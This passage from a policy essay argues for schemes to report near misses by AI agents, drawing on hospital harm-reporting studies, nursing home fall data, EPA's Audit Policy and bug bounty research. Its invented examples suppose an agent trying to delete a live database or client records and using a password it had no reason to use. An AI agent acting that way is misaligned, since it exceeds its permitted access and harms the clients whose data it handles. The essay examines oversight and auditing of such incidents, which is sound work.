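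Still, by 2019 over half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation under the Act, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But few of these organisations pass reports on to the national network of databases that the Act set up, which accepts near misses as well as harm. Only 3 of the 44 that worked with hospitals sent it data in 2022. The network received 200,110 reports that year, while one patient safety organisation says it collects 500,000 a year. Contributing takes work, as about half the organisations don't use the required format. They also get little back, and the experts whom the inspector general interviewed thought the published analysis too general to be much use.

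Some hospitals also fear that the health department will punish them for what they submit, even though a contractor removes identifying details first and the department never sees the originals. The agency in charge has since clarified the protections, and HHS OIG closed its related recommendation as implemented in March 2026. Aviation has dealt with this sort of fear by keeping its promises to people who report for half a century.

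Patient advocates made the opposite complaint to the inspector general, that hospitals may report events to a patient safety organisation solely to keep the information from patients and families. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens, but anyone designing a privilege for AI companies should expect the same accusation.

### Counting the harm that nobody reported

To measure underreporting, someone has to count events without relying on the people who were supposed to report them. In a hospital, reviewers can read the records of a sample of patients, list every harm they find, and check how many of them appear in the hospital's reporting system.

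In *Health Affairs*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm to patients, using 795 patient records from three hospitals. The first was the Global Trigger Tool, in which two or three hospital employees systematically review each chart for clues that something went wrong. The second was an automated screen based on discharge codes, and the third was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems. According to American Medical News (2011), the chart review found 354 events, the automated screen found 35, and staff had voluntarily reported 4.

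The voluntary systems therefore captured about 1% of the harm. None of the four reports concerned a death or a life-saving intervention, although the chart review found 18 such events. California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds* gives a combined total of 393, which is the sum of the three counts. If that total counts each event once, no two methods found the same event, and the chart review, though far more complete than voluntary reporting, missed all four events that staff reported.

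Three hospitals are too few to represent a country, so the national figure comes from HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The inspector general's staff took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. They screened the patients' records for signs of trouble, such as a diagnosis that was absent on admission or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then reviewed the 420 flagged cases and found 302 harm events. The inspector general asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system had captured the event, and received answers about 293 of the events.

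The hospitals had captured 40 of the events, or an estimated 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). They had captured only 2 of the 18 most serious events, which involved death or permanent disability. Staff reported all five falls with injury, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Excess fluid builds up over hours, so it is harder to notice than a sudden fall. The true reporting rate may be somewhat higher, because the inspector general asked for the reports roughly two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost them or been reluctant to hand them over.

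The HHS inspector general has since repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals answered questions about 266 events. They had missed 49% of them, captured 94, and gave unclear answers about the rest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

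The newer study counted an event as captured if it appeared in any surveillance system, not only in an incident report, so its figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 14%. Hospitals most often caught the 94 events through their own record reviews (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from hospitals searching for harm rather than from staff reporting more of it.

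Events that hospitals capture internally may still go unreported to anyone outside. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that state or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events externally, and that hospitals had reported 5 of those. They had reported 1 of the 8 that states required, and the 7 they had not reported included two deaths. They had also voluntarily reported 7 of the 79 events that no rule covered. These figures exclude anything sent to patient safety organisations, because the 2005 Act keeps that information from the inspector general too.

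### Which causes privilege can cure

In the 2012 study, the inspector general asked hospital administrators why each unreported event had been missed. For 62% of all events, they said staff probably hadn't seen the event as reportable. Often there was no perceptible mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened all the time. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that in these cases staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report.

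Legal privilege doesn't help when a nurse doesn't realise there is anything to report or doesn't have time to report it. Even if fear of lawsuits explained every event in the 25% group and privilege removed that fear completely, hospitals would have captured only 38% of the harm.

One weakness of the estimate is that administrators answered on behalf of their staff. Managers may be more willing to say that staff did not recognise an event than that staff were afraid of them, so the 62% could include some fear of blame. The study did not measure fear directly. Privilege should help with fear of litigation, but fear of a manager needs a different remedy. The 2005 Act forbids hospitals from punishing staff for making a good-faith report, but a manager who learns of the error in another way can still discipline the nurse for it.

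Staff may also have seen earlier reports come to nothing. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy or practice after 5. In the newer study, they had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. Inaction could understandably lead staff to stop reporting, though neither result proves that it did. Privilege might help a little by making it safer to write a candid analysis, but it can't make the hospital act on one.

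The timing of the two studies is also suggestive. The first study's patients were discharged a month before the health department published the final rule implementing the 2005 Act. By the time of the second, most of the sampled hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, but the sample as a whole still missed about half the harm. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals said another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. Some hospitals required a report only when an event led to serious injury or death.

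The obvious way to help staff recognise reportable events is to give them a clear list. For the 2012 study, the inspector general interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals. All of the hospitals told staff to report any harm, but none had such a list. AI companies could easily repeat this mistake by telling engineers to report "anything concerning". In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that vague duties to report AI problems could discourage participation or flood the system with poor reports. They recommend starting with compulsory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for milder ones. That sounds sensible, though the 5 out of 15 result suggests that hospitals struggle even with narrow compulsory lists. When the inspector general asked hospitals about the unreported infections, they either wrongly believed that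 the cases fell outside the criteria or could not determine whether anyone had reported them.

### Why more reports can be good news

As in aviation, a rise in reports may only mean that people report more of what happens. If a hospital has 100 harmful events one year and staff report 14% of them, then has 90 the next year and staff report 40%, reports rise from 14 to 36 even though the hospital has become safer. Ten of the administrators in the 2012 study said they had trouble interpreting their own data for this reason.

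Rewarding low counts makes the data worse, because the easiest way to lower the count is to stop reporting. The US government publishes each nursing home's rate of serious falls on its Care Compare website to help families choose a safe home, but the homes supply the data themselves. Between July 2022 and June 2023, Medicare residents had 42,236 falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, and nursing homes failed to report 43% of them, according to HHS OIG (2026). For-profit homes left out 45% of theirs, and government-owned homes left out 33%.

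The inspector general's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls. A family using the website to find a safe home could easily have picked one that was failing to report them. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) describes the same pattern among companies that provide care in people's homes, which left out 55% of serious falls.

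These homes had a legal duty to report, and the events had put people in hospital. A deployer of AI agents could much more easily leave out a blocked deletion that harmed nobody. If insurers or customers gave better terms to companies with few reported near misses, they would probably get fewer reports without getting safer agents.

### Auditing an agent's logs

An auditor could estimate underreporting by agent deployers in the same way, using activity logs in place of medical records. The auditor would need a written definition of a near miss, a complete list of the tasks the agent performed, and a random sample of those tasks, including ones that seemed to go well. Software could then flag suspicious logs, such as those with a refused permission, a blocked payment, a restored backup or a password the agent had no reason to use. People who understand the task would read the flagged logs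 and decide which ones show near misses. Ideally they wouldn't know which events the company had reported, so that its judgement didn't influence theirs.

Suppose the payroll company's agent performs 50,000 tasks a year, and the company reports 60 near misses. The auditor samples 2,000 tasks and finds 12 near misses, a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, the agent had about 300 near misses that year, and the company reported about 20% of them. The table adds a second year. All the numbers are invented.

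| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported | 60 | 100 |
| Near misses in a sample of 2,000 tasks | 12 | 10 |
| Estimated near misses in all 50,000 tasks | 300 | 250 |
| Estimated share reported | 20% | 40% |

The audit suggests that the company became better at reporting, although the first row alone would make it look as if the agent had become much more dangerous. The audit is weak evidence about whether the agent became safer, since the difference between 12 and 10 could easily be chance. A customer or insurer who wanted to encourage reporting could base rewards on the last row instead of the first.

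The estimates are rough because the sample contains only 12 near misses. The 95% range for the first year runs from about 155 to 525 near misses, so the company may have reported from 11% to 39% of them. The auditor can also check whether the company reported each of the 12. If it reported 2, that is 17%, which is consistent with the estimate of 20%.

The software may also fail to flag some near misses. Suppose it flagged 200 of the 2,000 logs, and all 12 near misses came from those. The auditor then reads 180 of the 1,800 unflagged logs and finds one more. That implies about ten near misses among the unflagged logs, which would raise the yearly estimate to 550 and lower the share reported to 11%. The hospital studies have the same weakness, since physicians in the 2012 study read only the cases that the first screen flagged.

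At half an hour per log and $100 an hour, reading 380 logs would cost $19,000. This is part of the verification cost, the time and money needed to establish whether reports are true, complete and important. AI could probably do much of the reading, which would allow larger samples. Larger samples would help auditors find rare events, since something that happens once in 50,000 tasks has only a 4% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,000. An auditor worried about disasters should sample more heavily from risky tasks, such as those that can delete records or move money, and adjust the estimate to account for the uneven sampling.

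The harder problem is getting complete logs. A hospital needs medical records to treat patients and bill for treatment, so the records exist whether or not anybody wants to measure harm. A deployer can run an agent while keeping few logs, or delete awkward ones before an audit. Records held by somebody else would help. The inspector general caught the home care companies by comparing their reports with Medicare claims, and an auditor could compare the payroll company's logs with its bank's list of declined payments, though this would work only for events that reached the bank.

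The auditor also needs permission to examine records. The US government pays for Medicare patients' care, so its inspector general is in a strong position to ask hospitals for theirs. Most deployers have no comparable payer, but a large customer or an insurer could make an audit a condition of doing business.

A company might refuse an audit because it could uncover evidence for a lawsuit. A law modelled on the 2005 Act could protect the auditor's analysis while still letting courts obtain the underlying logs. Alternatively, HHS OIG suggests that hospitals could each run the same query on their own data and submit only the results. Deployers could do the same without handing over customers' information, but someone would still have to check that they ran the query on all their logs.

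## Environmental violations: reduced penalties and what companies chose to disclose

Hospital staff mostly failed to report harm because they didn't think it was reportable. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), by contrast, has dealt with companies that know they have committed a violation and must decide whether to disclose it. Under EPA's Audit Policy, adopted in 1995, a company that finds, discloses and fixes its own violation can pay a much smaller penalty. EPA also keeps records of the violations it catches through ordinary enforcement, so researchers can compare them with the ones companies disclose.

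EPA needs companies to look for violations because it cannot check everything itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) report in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas facilities alone. But some companies that found illegal emissions and told regulators, including the brewer Coors in a well-known Colorado case, received large fines for problems the regulators might never have noticed. Industry called for protection, and EPA responded with the Audit Policy.

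### What EPA offers

Environmental fines generally have two parts, as EPA explains. The gravity-based part depends on how serious the violation was. The other part takes back whatever the company gained by breaking the law, such as the price of a filter it never bought. A company that meets all nine conditions in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the revised text of the policy, pays none of the gravity-based part, though EPA can still collect the economic benefit. The conditions are:

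1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It tells EPA in writing within 21 days of the discovery.
4. It does so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
5. It corrects the violation, in most cases within 60 days.
6. It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
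7. It has not committed a similar violation in the past several years.
8. The violation did not cause serious harm, could not have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment", and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
9. The company cooperates with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets 75% off the gravity-based part. EPA also says it won't recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify and won't routinely ask for their audit reports. These are guidelines for officials, so a company cannot enforce them in court. The terms have been stable, and EPA (2021) still offered the full reduction on nine conditions.

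The telephone company GTE had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. By disclosing these violations under the policy, it avoided a gravity-based penalty of $2.38 million and paid only $52,264, the economic benefit it had gained by not complying.

The eighth condition would be a bad one to copy for near misses. An agent that almost deleted a hospital's records may well have presented an imminent danger, and other deployers most need to hear about events like that. EPA has rarely used the condition. Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and EPA refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to agency figures quoted in EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. Either the agency reads the condition narrowly or companies with dangerous violations seldom come forward.

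### How a lower fine can preserve deterrence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can reduce fines for people who confess without encouraging violations, if it sets the reduced fine at the right level.

Suppose the regulator catches a violation with probability p and then imposes a fine F. A company that cares only about its average costs expects to lose p × F by keeping quiet. If the regulator offers a fine r to companies that report, the company will report when

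**r ≤ p × F**

With p = 5% and F = $1 million, silence costs $50,000 on average, so the company would rather report and pay $49,000.

The offer affects the company's earlier decision whether to break the law. Without it, the company commits the violation if it would gain more than $50,000; the offer lowers that threshold to $49,000. If r is just below p × F, the two thresholds are almost identical, so the offer leads to hardly any extra violations.

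The regulator, however, has less work to do. Say there are 1,000 companies, 200 of them break the law, the fine is $1 million, and an inspection costs $20,000. Without the offer, the regulator inspects 50 companies at random so that each violator has a 5% chance of being caught. It catches 10 on average and collects $10 million. With the offer, all 200 violators report and pay just under $50,000 each, which comes to almost the same total. The regulator then inspects only 5% of the other 800, or 40 companies, and saves $200,000. Companies that dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a known amount instead of facing a small chance of a $1 million fine.

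The regulator still has to do some inspections, because without them p would fall to zero and no company would pay anything to report. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an economic evaluation of the Audit Policy, likewise concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but does not eliminate them.

The right reduction depends heavily on the chance of detection, as the table shows for a $1 million fine.

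| Chance of detection | Highest fine a company would pay to report | Reduction from the full fine |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $600,000 | 40% |
| 5% | $50,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 99.9% |

Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual penalty reductions were often too small to get people to report. A complete waiver is too generous when p is well above zero, because a company could break the law, report itself and pay nothing. EPA limits this problem by collecting the economic benefit of the violation, so the company doesn't profit from it.

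### Near misses and the worry about carelessness

For most agent near misses, p is close to zero because nobody outside the company saw anything, so the fine for companies that report must also be close to zero. At a 0.1% chance of detection, a $1 million fine provides only $1,000 of deterrence per event, so the regulator might as well waive it entirely for companies that report.

But a waiver would still produce few reports. Preparing a report cost the payroll company $50,000 in the earlier example, so even with no risk of lawsuits, the regulator would have to pay it about $49,000 to make reporting worthwhile. Kaplow and Shavell note that rewards for truthful reports could improve matters further in their model, though regulators don't offer them in practice. As in aviation, there is also no penalty to waive if the near miss broke no rule.

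The savings from fewer investigations also almost disappear. In the example above, each report from a violator saves the regulator 5% of a $20,000 inspection, or $1,000. At a 0.1% chance of detection, it saves $20, which is less than NASA spends on processing an aviation report. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that administrative costs can outweigh the savings. The case for a near-miss scheme therefore has to rest on what other companies learn from the reports, which their model leaves out.

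The standard objection to immunity is that companies expecting forgiveness will take less care. EPA worried that state laws that went further than its own policy would have this effect. By August 2001, 21 states gave some form of immunity to companies that disclosed violations. EPA criticised "secrecy and amnesty" policies and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them.

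One reply is that the protection can cover the report while leaving the company liable for harm. Suppose the payroll company could spend $30,000 a year on a separate backup that cuts the annual chance of destroying its clients' records from 2% to 1%. If such an accident would bring $5 million in claims, the backup saves an average of $50,000 a year and is worth buying. Immunity for near-miss reports wouldn't change that calculation, but immunity for the accident would remove the claims and most of the reason to buy the backup.

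This reply mostly works, but protecting the report can still weaken liability somewhat. If the agent later destroys the records, a law that keeps the report out of court makes it harder for the clients' lawyers to prove that the company had reported the same weakness months earlier and done nothing. A legislature could deal with this by protecting only companies that fix the problem by a deadline, as EPA does, and by letting courts see the original logs.

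### Mostly paperwork

Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the 137 Audit Policy cases in EPA's files from 1994 to 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations. They compared these with about 21,300 violations that EPA pursued in the ordinary way over the same years.

Failures to report something or to keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but only 17% of those in the ordinary cases. The law that companies most often admitted breaking requires them to notify authorities about potential chemical hazards. It accounted for 58% of disclosed violations but hardly appeared in the ordinary cases. The section of law that companies most often broke in EPA's administrative cases covers unauthorised discharges into water, and very few of the disclosed violations fell under it.

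Paperwork can be important because local authorities need to know about dangerous chemicals to prepare for a spill. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines EPA proposed before any reduction, as a rough measure of severity. These fines averaged $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in administrative cases and $527,236 in cases that went to court.

Three large cases supplied 1,493 of the disclosed violations, and about half of the fines in the ordinary cases were missing, but neither problem seems to explain such a large gap. Paperwork still dominated the disclosures when the researchers counted only one violation per case, and the disclosed violations still looked less severe when they treated every missing fine as zero. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had broken the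 law without using it. It also found that companies tended to use the policy to disclose violations of reporting requirements rather than more serious ones.

The structure of the discount may explain much of this. Let x be the gravity-based share of the fine. A company that reports pays only the economic benefit, (1 − x) × F, while a silent one expects to pay p × F. Reporting is cheaper when

**x > 1 − p**

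If the chance of detection is 5%, the gravity-based share of the fine has to exceed 95% for reporting to cost less than staying silent. GTE's share was 98%, because failing to file a form about batteries saves a company very little. A factory that doesn't buy pollution equipment may save a lot. If $200,000 of a $1 million fine is economic benefit, the factory would pay $200,000 if it reported and $50,000 on average if it didn't, so it stays silent.

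This can't be the full explanation, because Pfaff and Sanchirico knew in only eight of the cases how EPA had split the fine. Private lawsuits probably matter too. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that a company generally can't be sued over a paperwork violation it has corrected, while an illegal discharge that harmed someone is more likely to support a claim. Paperwork violations may also be cheaper to find.

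Some companies may have found serious violations, fixed them and told nobody. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that this might count as a success for pollution, and they suggest that EPA could lower fines for companies that audit themselves even if they don't disclose what they find. The same policy would be less useful for agent near misses, because other companies can't learn from problems that are fixed privately.

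### Did the threat of inspection prompt disclosures?

The model predicts that companies will disclose more when they think the regulator is likely to catch them. Short and Toffel tested this in *Turning Themselves In* (2008), using a comprehensive dataset on the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if EPA or a state had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

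*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy. But every company in its comparison group had been caught breaking the law. Regulators often catch companies by inspecting them, so that group had probably been inspected more than most, which would tend to hide any effect of inspections on disclosure. This makes Short and Toffel's result seem more believable, and their result also fits the finding that companies disclose cyber-attacks when investors already suspect them.

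Short and Toffel also found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that legal privilege for audits did. This suggests that keeping near-miss reports out of court may not be enough to get companies to submit them. However, audit privilege mainly protects a company's internal documents, and a company can have that protection without telling the regulator anything.

### What happened after companies disclosed

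If companies disclose because they have started to take the rules seriously, they should have fewer accidents afterwards. Toffel and Short (2008) tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a working paper on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had not. The matched facilities had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. They followed the full sample of 19,986 facilities from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

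Facilities that disclosed later had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, relative to the matched facilities. That is about 0.35 fewer releases a year, compared with an earlier average of 1.7 per facility. Regulators also inspected the facilities that disclosed 17% less often.

The improvement was concentrated among facilities with clean records, meaning no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the disclosure or the two years before it. Their releases and inspections both fell by 23%. Among facilities with poor records, neither changed by a statistically significant amount. Disclosures therefore seem to have been useful to regulators only when they came from facilities with clean records.

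In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) reported that companies which disclosed violations went on to comply better and pollute less, and that regulators shifted enforcement away from these companies. Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment was justified.

Facilities report their own releases to EPA, so the decline could partly reflect less reporting instead of fewer accidents, as with the nursing homes that left out falls. The figures might also understate the decline, since a facility that audits itself more carefully should notice more releases.

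Selection is harder to deal with. Matching makes the two groups similar in their inspection histories, and the researchers' method also removes fixed differences between facilities, such as location. But it cannot remove a difference that appears at the same time as the disclosure. For example, a factory might hire a conscientious new environmental manager who reports an old violation in March and replaces the leaking tanks in June. Releases would fall after the disclosure, but the Audit Policy would not have caused the fall, except perhaps by lowering the penalty for the violation the manager reported.

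This may not matter to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, who only needs to know that companies that disclose tend to behave better. It matters a great deal to a legislator who hopes a safe harbour will make careless deployers careful, and the results for facilities with poor records give little reason to expect that it will.

### Small matters, good timing and lighter supervision

A company can be truthful in every disclosure and still choose strategically what to disclose and when. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspect that at least a few companies disclosed minor violations to distract EPA from major ones, though their conversations with EPA staff about this were inconclusive. EPA also had a reason to welcome large numbers, because it cited the hundreds of organisations using the policy as evidence of success. A deployer rewarded for the number of near misses it reports could submit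 600 cases of an agent being refused permission and leave out the one case where an agent tried to delete a live database. Auditing randomly chosen logs would help reveal this, provided the auditor graded near misses by severity as well as counting them.

Companies can also choose when to disclose. Soon after the GTE settlement, ten other telecommunications companies reached agreements with EPA covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities, again mostly failures to report. GTE's case had presumably shown them that EPA might investigate them too. In the model, if the chance of detection, p, rose from 1% to 30%, a company would need a gravity-based share of only 70%, instead of 99%, to make reporting worthwhile. A more innocent explanation is that the case prompted them to check their own batteries. The timing of some AI companies' disclosures in 2026 raises similar doubts.

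EPA's fourth condition is supposed to exclude companies that confess just before a regulator finds out, but officials applying it have to guess what they would have discovered on their own. The 21-day limit is also hard to apply, because it starts when the company discovers the violation, and the company may hold the only record of that date. Kaplow and Shavell suggest giving a large reduction to someone who confesses when the police have little evidence and a small one to someone who waits until they have plenty. An AI regulator could likewise give full protection to a deployer that reports before anyone has asked questions, and less to one that reports after a similar incident elsewhere has made the news.

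Companies may also disclose in the hope of being inspected less. EPA never promised this, and its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. On average, though, companies that disclosed were inspected less. Inspecting a company less is sensible if it has earned that trust, but the Southwest case shows how badly things can go when an inspector trusts a company too much.

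Most deployers of AI agents have no government inspector to avoid, but they may have insurers and large customers who check their controls. An insurer could reasonably do fewer routine checks on a deployer that reports near misses and has a good record. It should keep some random checks, because otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny by regularly filing trivial reports.

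## Software vulnerabilities: public credit, legal protection and the cost of checking reports

Anyone who invites reports has to read the trivial ones too. Software companies know this well, because they have invited strangers to report security flaws in their products for about thirty years. In return they offer public thanks, a promise not to sue and sometimes money, much like the incentives people propose for reporting agent near misses. But almost all the evidence comes from people reporting flaws in somebody else's product, while a near-miss scheme would ask a company to report on itself.

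### From report to credit

Before 2020, people who noticed a flaw on a US government website often had nobody to report it to. CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) describes a hypothetical person who sends a short email, tries a few contacts when it bounces, and then complains on Twitter. A vulnerability disclosure programme solves this by publishing a policy on where to send reports and which systems outsiders may test. The policy usually includes a safe harbour, which is the organisation's promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.

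Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* gives the timeline of one report from 2020. Researchers at Code White, a German security company, found a flaw in a Sophos firewall that could have let an attacker run code on it.

1. **Report.** Code White submitted the flaw late on 4 May through Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes for its clients. Sophos confirmed receipt about an hour later.
2. **Triage.** Somebody has to check whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. Sophos reproduced this one in under 14 hours.
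3. **Fix.** Sophos sent out an automatic update the same day. On 16 May the researchers reported a possible way around it, and Sophos released a second update five days later.
4. **Publication and credit.** Code White described the flaw on its blog on 13 July, in coordination with Sophos.

Triage can take more than one round. On the US government's shared platform, a contractor screens reports, then the agency concerned validates them again, according to CISA's *VDP Platform FAQ* (2024).

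Bug bounty programmes also pay people for reporting vulnerabilities. Sophos offers up to $80,000 for the worst flaws, but has paid an average of about $450 for each of the 1,343 vulnerabilities it has rewarded since 2017. Many programmes pay nothing. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the toolmaker pwnkit, found that 298 of the 590 programmes visible to one account on HackerOne, Bugcrowd's main rival, offered no bounty.

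### Outsiders change the odds

In the reporting inequality, an outside researcher mainly raises q, the chance that a problem comes out anyway. Once Code White found the firewall flaw, Sophos could not keep it secret by doing nothing, because the researchers could publish it themselves. Researchers commonly set a publication deadline for this reason.

Through disclosure programmes, outsiders can find weaknesses in the models and tools that AI agents use, but few near misses. A researcher could connect the payroll company's AI model to a test database and discover that it tends to delete the wrong table, but could not discover that the company's own agent tried to do that last Tuesday.

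The researcher gets credit for the report, and the safe harbour protects the researcher from legal action by the company. The company gets useful information, but also work and some embarrassment. Evidence on what motivates researchers may therefore apply better to an engineer deciding whether to speak up than to the engineer's employer.

### Vendors that number their own flaws

Software vendors sometimes report flaws in their own products. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each listed flaw a number, so that customers and security tools can tell which flaw a vendor means. Many vendors are "CVE numbering authorities", which can assign these numbers to flaws in their own products.

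One of them is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and televisions. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), announced in early October that the next release would fix 22 flaws, one of high severity. He withheld the details of the serious flaw until the fix was ready, so that attackers could not use them first. Paying customers and the people who package curl for operating systems would hear about it slightly earlier.

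A vendor has a practical reason to publish flaws, because its customers need to install the update. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power company whose vulnerability scanner had found an old copy of curl's library on a Windows computer. The scanner recognised the version because its flaws were public. Another application had installed the file, so Stenberg couldn't update it, but the company at least knew it had a problem.

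A vendor can instead fix a flaw silently, by including the repair in an ordinary update without mentioning it. This avoids bad publicity, and the vendor can say that it is keeping information from attackers. However, a skilled attacker can compare the two versions and work out what changed, while customers who do not know about the flaw have no reason to install the update quickly. A silent fix that goes unnoticed gets no entry in the CVE catalogue, so the number of CVEs does not show how many flaws a vendor fixed this way.

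If the payroll company corrects its agent's permissions and says nothing, that is also a silent fix. The company has less reason to publish than a software vendor, because its clients don't have to install anything. A developer or toolmaker whose customers must change a setting to be safe is more like a software vendor.

The curl project is an unusual vendor because no company owns it, and anyone can read its code and see each change, which makes silent fixes hard to hide. In another post, *The pressure*, Stenberg admits to being jealous of projects that once shipped a horrible bug, because some of them got attention and funding afterwards. Curl apparently received less money for decades of careful work and candid reporting than it might have after such a bug.

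A vendor that assigns vulnerability numbers to flaws in its own software also decides which flaws qualify. When an AI scanner reported 45 problems in curl, the project accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). It also lowered the scanner's one "medium" rating to "low". Those decisions may well be right, but a vendor could make similar ones in bad faith to keep its public record short. A deployer would have the same freedom if it set its own threshold for near misses.

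The catalogue's rules also have limited force. Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, even though they had learned beforehand that numbering authorities must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg reasoned that the authority above curl could assign a number in an emergency. No emergency arose that month.

### How much does payment matter?

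If researchers report mostly for money, a scheme that offers only credit will struggle. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) tested this with HackerOne's data from August 2014 to January 2020. The data included over 3,800 monthly observations of individual programmes, which had received more than 50,000 valid reports in total.

They estimated a price elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, so a company that raised its bounties by 10% would get only 1% to 2% more valid reports. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and their estimates imply that doubling its bounties would add about half a report a month.

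Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers are largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience, reputation and altruism. That is plausible, but researchers' weak response to money doesn't directly show that credit motivates them strongly. If they mainly wanted fame, they should favour famous companies, yet a programme in the top quarter for Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one in the bottom quarter. HackerOne does say that researchers become much more active when a company starts publishing the flaws they find, but it sells these programmes and may be biased.

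Another explanation is that the easy flaws run out, so a bigger bounty can't produce many more reports. Older programmes did receive fewer reports. The study could not control for how severe the flaws were, which the researchers think made their elasticity estimate too low, and its fullest model explained only about 40% of the variation in reports. Ng worked for HackerOne. All the programmes paid something, so the data cannot show what happens when a company stops paying.

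Google's experience suggests that higher rewards matter more for the best reports. In July 2024 it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) covers 957 flaws that 487 researchers found in 2023 and 2024. The elasticity was 0.206 overall, close to the HackerOne estimate, but 7.24 for the top tier and 2.16 for reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional.

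The top-tier figure is based on very few flaws. Researchers found about 6 in the 18 months before rewards rose and 20 in the 6 months after. The 95% confidence interval for the elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32. Google also launched a separate cloud bounty in October 2024, which may have attracted extra attention, but its programmes with unchanged rewards saw no significant increase. Experienced researchers seem to have turned to harder targets, and a small number of very productive newcomers joined them. Some of the newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, which would make the overall gain for security smaller.

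For near misses, this suggests giving much more credit for serious events than for routine ones, instead of a fixed amount per report. But both studies measure how hard people search for flaws they don't yet know about. The payroll company already has the blocked deletion in its logs and needs a reason to disclose it, and neither elasticity measures willingness to disclose.

Surveys don't settle how credit compares with payment either. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which bug hunters named rewards as one of their most important motives, so reputation is unlikely to be the only one. But people can care about being paid without searching much harder when rewards increase.

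Paying for reports can also attract people who have exploited the flaws they report. In 2022, Sophos paid $20,000 to a pseudonymous researcher who reported a previously unknown flaw and did not want credit. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but their device appeared to be in China, and Sophos later found that attackers had been using the flaw before the report. Sophos says it cannot prove a connection. If there was one, somebody exploited the flaw and then sold it to Sophos, which would be an extreme case of strategic reporting.

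### Legal fear and an order to open the door

The evidence on legal fear is more direct. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, in which nearly 25% said they had not reported a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability. This is the share of researchers who had ever done so, not the share of flaws that went unreported. The sample also leaves out people whom legal threats had scared away from the work. HackerOne said at the time that 93% of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies had no disclosure policy.

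Having a policy doesn't guarantee good protection. HackerOne offers a standard safe harbour that companies can adopt, but pwnkit found it in only 29% of the programmes it counted, and the rest wrote their own or had none. HackerOne limits the protection to good-faith research, which excludes acts such as extortion.

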